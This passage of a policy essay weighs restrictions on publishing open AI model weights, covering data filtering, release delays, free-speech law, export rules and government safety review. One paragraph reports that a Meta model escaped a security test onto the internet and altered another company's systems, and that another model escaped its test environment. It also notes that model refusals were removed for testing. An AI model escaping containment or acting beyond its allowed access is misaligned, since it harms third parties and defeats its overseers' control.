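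Excluding dangerous material from a model's training data protects against people who use the model without modifying it, and perhaps against those who can't get the data to retrain it. It would not stop a competent laboratory. Removing only part of the material may achieve even less. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found no sign that this had weakened the model in biology.

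The exclusion also deprives honest virologists of help in designing vaccines. A developer could give them a second, unfiltered model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that could make this cheaper by concentrating the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep it in the version for vetted scientists.

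### How much time withholding buys

Keeping a model's weights secret delays attackers only until someone else publishes a comparable model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had cited a lag of six to twelve months.

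These figures summarise many tests, so open models may catch up sooner on one dangerous task and later on another. They also apply only to the leading companies, because a company whose model is no better than the best open one gains no time by withholding it.

In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue that a delay before release matters only if it lets someone fix a problem. During a four-month delay, open-source maintainers working at their recent pace would clear less than a tenth of their backlog of Anthropic's reports, though large software makers work much faster.

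For biology, Trump and colleagues suggest using the delay to update DNA-order screening, check diagnostic tests and run public-health exercises. They think 30 days is a useful pause for software but a poor guide to whether biological defences are ready, so they would end a delay when particular work is complete, not on a set date. A developer can promise this for its own model but can't make its competitors wait. In four months, DNA companies could probably update their software, but health agencies could not prepare for a new pandemic virus.

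### Small steps and shared responsibility

The lag depends partly on developers' decisions. Each developer may truthfully report that publishing its new model would add very little risk compared with the best open model already available. But these small increases can add up. Suppose attackers who use today's open models succeed 1% of the time. If each of the next ten releases raises that rate by one percentage point, attackers will then succeed 11% of the time. Wallace and colleagues warn of this possibility and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

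Simultaneous releases create a different problem. Suppose two companies have each built a model that would raise the success rate of 100 attackers from 1% to 11%, and both plan to publish the weights in the same week.

| Companies that publish | Chance of success | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 11% | 11 |
| Only the first | 11% | 11 |
| Only the second | 11% | 11 |
| Neither | 1% | 1 |

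Suppose two companies each publish the weights of a model, and either model alone would enable the same ten attacks. Each company can correctly say that withholding its own model would prevent none of the attacks, but withholding both would prevent all ten. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. This explains why "they would have got it anyway" is an unsatisfying defence when both companies use it.

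It is less helpful to a company that knows its competitor will publish regardless. Withholding its own model would then deprive its users and protect nobody. To prevent the ten attacks, the same agreement or law must bind both companies. To notice gradual increases, they would also need to compare each release with both the previous one and a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2024.

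### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing certain weights would face a First Amendment challenge. Several organisations told NTIA that weights are, or may be, protected speech. One of them, the Abundance Institute, argued that weights communicate information to a computer, and that people who want to publish them have a free-speech interest in doing so.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagrees. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), he interprets the encryption cases as protecting source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody reads weights that way. They are a long list of numbers, and even an expert has to run the model or analyse it with other software to learn anything from them. Like Judge Krause, he denies that something becomes speech just because people can learn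 from it.

Rozenshtein distinguishes model weights from scientific measurements, which are also unreadable lists of numbers but which a court might well protect. People mainly use weights to make a computer do something, he argues, not to describe the world. He allows two exceptions. A ban that kept people from using AI models at all might violate the users' rights, as a ban on video games would. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights as a protest against regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message.

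Rozenshtein may underestimate how much weights matter to communication among scientists. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results and study how models work, and Kapoor and colleagues consider weights essential for some of that research. Under the Third Circuit's test for functional code, a publisher with good evidence of such communication might be able to show that the First Amendment applies, though the state could still try to justify its restriction.

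### Exports and government review

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them online. Officials thought the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time, and American export law generally doesn't cover published technology. As protection against dangerous weights, however, the rule was backwards, because publishing weights gives many more people access to them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

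An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can test its cyber abilities. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the scheme apparently leaves out open models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a trade association, both of which feared restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees with them that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but he wants open models to undergo the same review as closed ones and would ban any that fail.

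The gpt-oss test suggests that reviewers can remove an open model's refusals themselves and find out what the model is able to do. This is one answer to the common objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy's answer, that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, is weaker because the provider of a closed model can notice the attempt and close the account. He mentions a researcher who asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and got an answer. A review would have to establish whether the answer was any good, which MacCarthy does not report.

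Critics also say nobody could enforce a ban, because people all over the world would have copies within minutes. MacCarthy points out that most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Enforcing a ban through these companies would work fairly well for the largest models, which need expensive hardware, but not for models that run on a laptop. As with gun files, a ban would mostly stop people who aren't determined to get the weights.

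An American ban on publishing model weights would not stop developers in other countries, and Chinese companies publish some of the most capable open models. MacCarthy proposes making safety reviews a condition of access to the American market and seeking an agreement with China on a few narrow dangers, such as biological weapons. If China refused, a ban would burden American developers and law-abiding users far more than attackers abroad.

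The case for review is stronger where the danger does not depend on anyone's bad intentions. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Security researchers reported that Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, had also escaped its test environment, but without breaking into anything. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse the model from testing. If anything, it is a reason to test the model more carefully, because Meta could not correct copies that others had already downloaded.

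### Power in a few hands

The main objection to restricting weights is that it would leave a powerful technology, and much of the knowledge about it, to a few companies and governments. Kapoor and colleagues observe that only the developer of a closed model decides how it may behave, whereas people who have the weights can decide for themselves. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone. A scientist can repeat an experiment after the company has retired the version she used. The journalist in Pattison's study could use an open model to help evade the censors.

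This objection is stronger here than it was against the hydrogen-bomb injunction. Suppressing Morland's article would have kept one piece of knowledge from readers, whereas withholding weights denies people direct control over everything a model can do, most of which is harmless. The company keeps the model, and the government can probably still use it. If officials used it to watch or mislead citizens, the citizens would have to defend themselves with weaker tools, or with tools that a company could take away.

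Publishing weights spreads power only to a limited extent. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing to train the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices, and few organisations can spend that much on a model. The firms that make the chips and rent out the computers stay just as dominant when a model is open. People who rely on open models also depend on companies that may stop publishing them. Meta was once the best-known publisher of open weights, but it kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed.

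Some abilities should not be distributed widely. If anyone could make a pandemic virus, everyone's safety would depend on the most reckless person who tried. Citizens need independent sources of information and analysis to hold a government to account, but they don't need help with biological weapons. This argument for restriction covers only a few abilities. It applies less clearly to hacking skills, because defenders need them too, and it does not apply to writing, programming or ordinary science.

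The objection therefore rules out a general ban on open models, and probably any limit based on size alone. It is much weaker against a restriction on a specific ability that tests have shown to be dangerous. NTIA accepts that targeted restrictions may have fewer drawbacks than broad ones. A developer that can separate the dangerous knowledge from the rest can publish a filtered model with little loss to the public, although the filtering may not stay effective for long. Otherwise, the developer can delay publishing the weights to give defenders time to prepare, and offer outside researchers supervised access in the meantime.

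Somebody still has to decide when a delay begins and ends, and Trump and colleagues worry that companies will use it to hold off competitors or avoid scrutiny. They would require a developer to name the tested ability that justifies the delay and to state in advance what would end it. Independent auditors would check the evidence, and the public would get a report on what defenders had fixed. People would get access based on their work, such as diagnosing diseases or screening DNA orders, including people outside the developer's country.

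The American scheme of June 2026 falls well short of this because it is voluntary and its tests are classified. If a future government used the same tests to block publication, outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting them from a dangerous model or keeping a useful one for itself.
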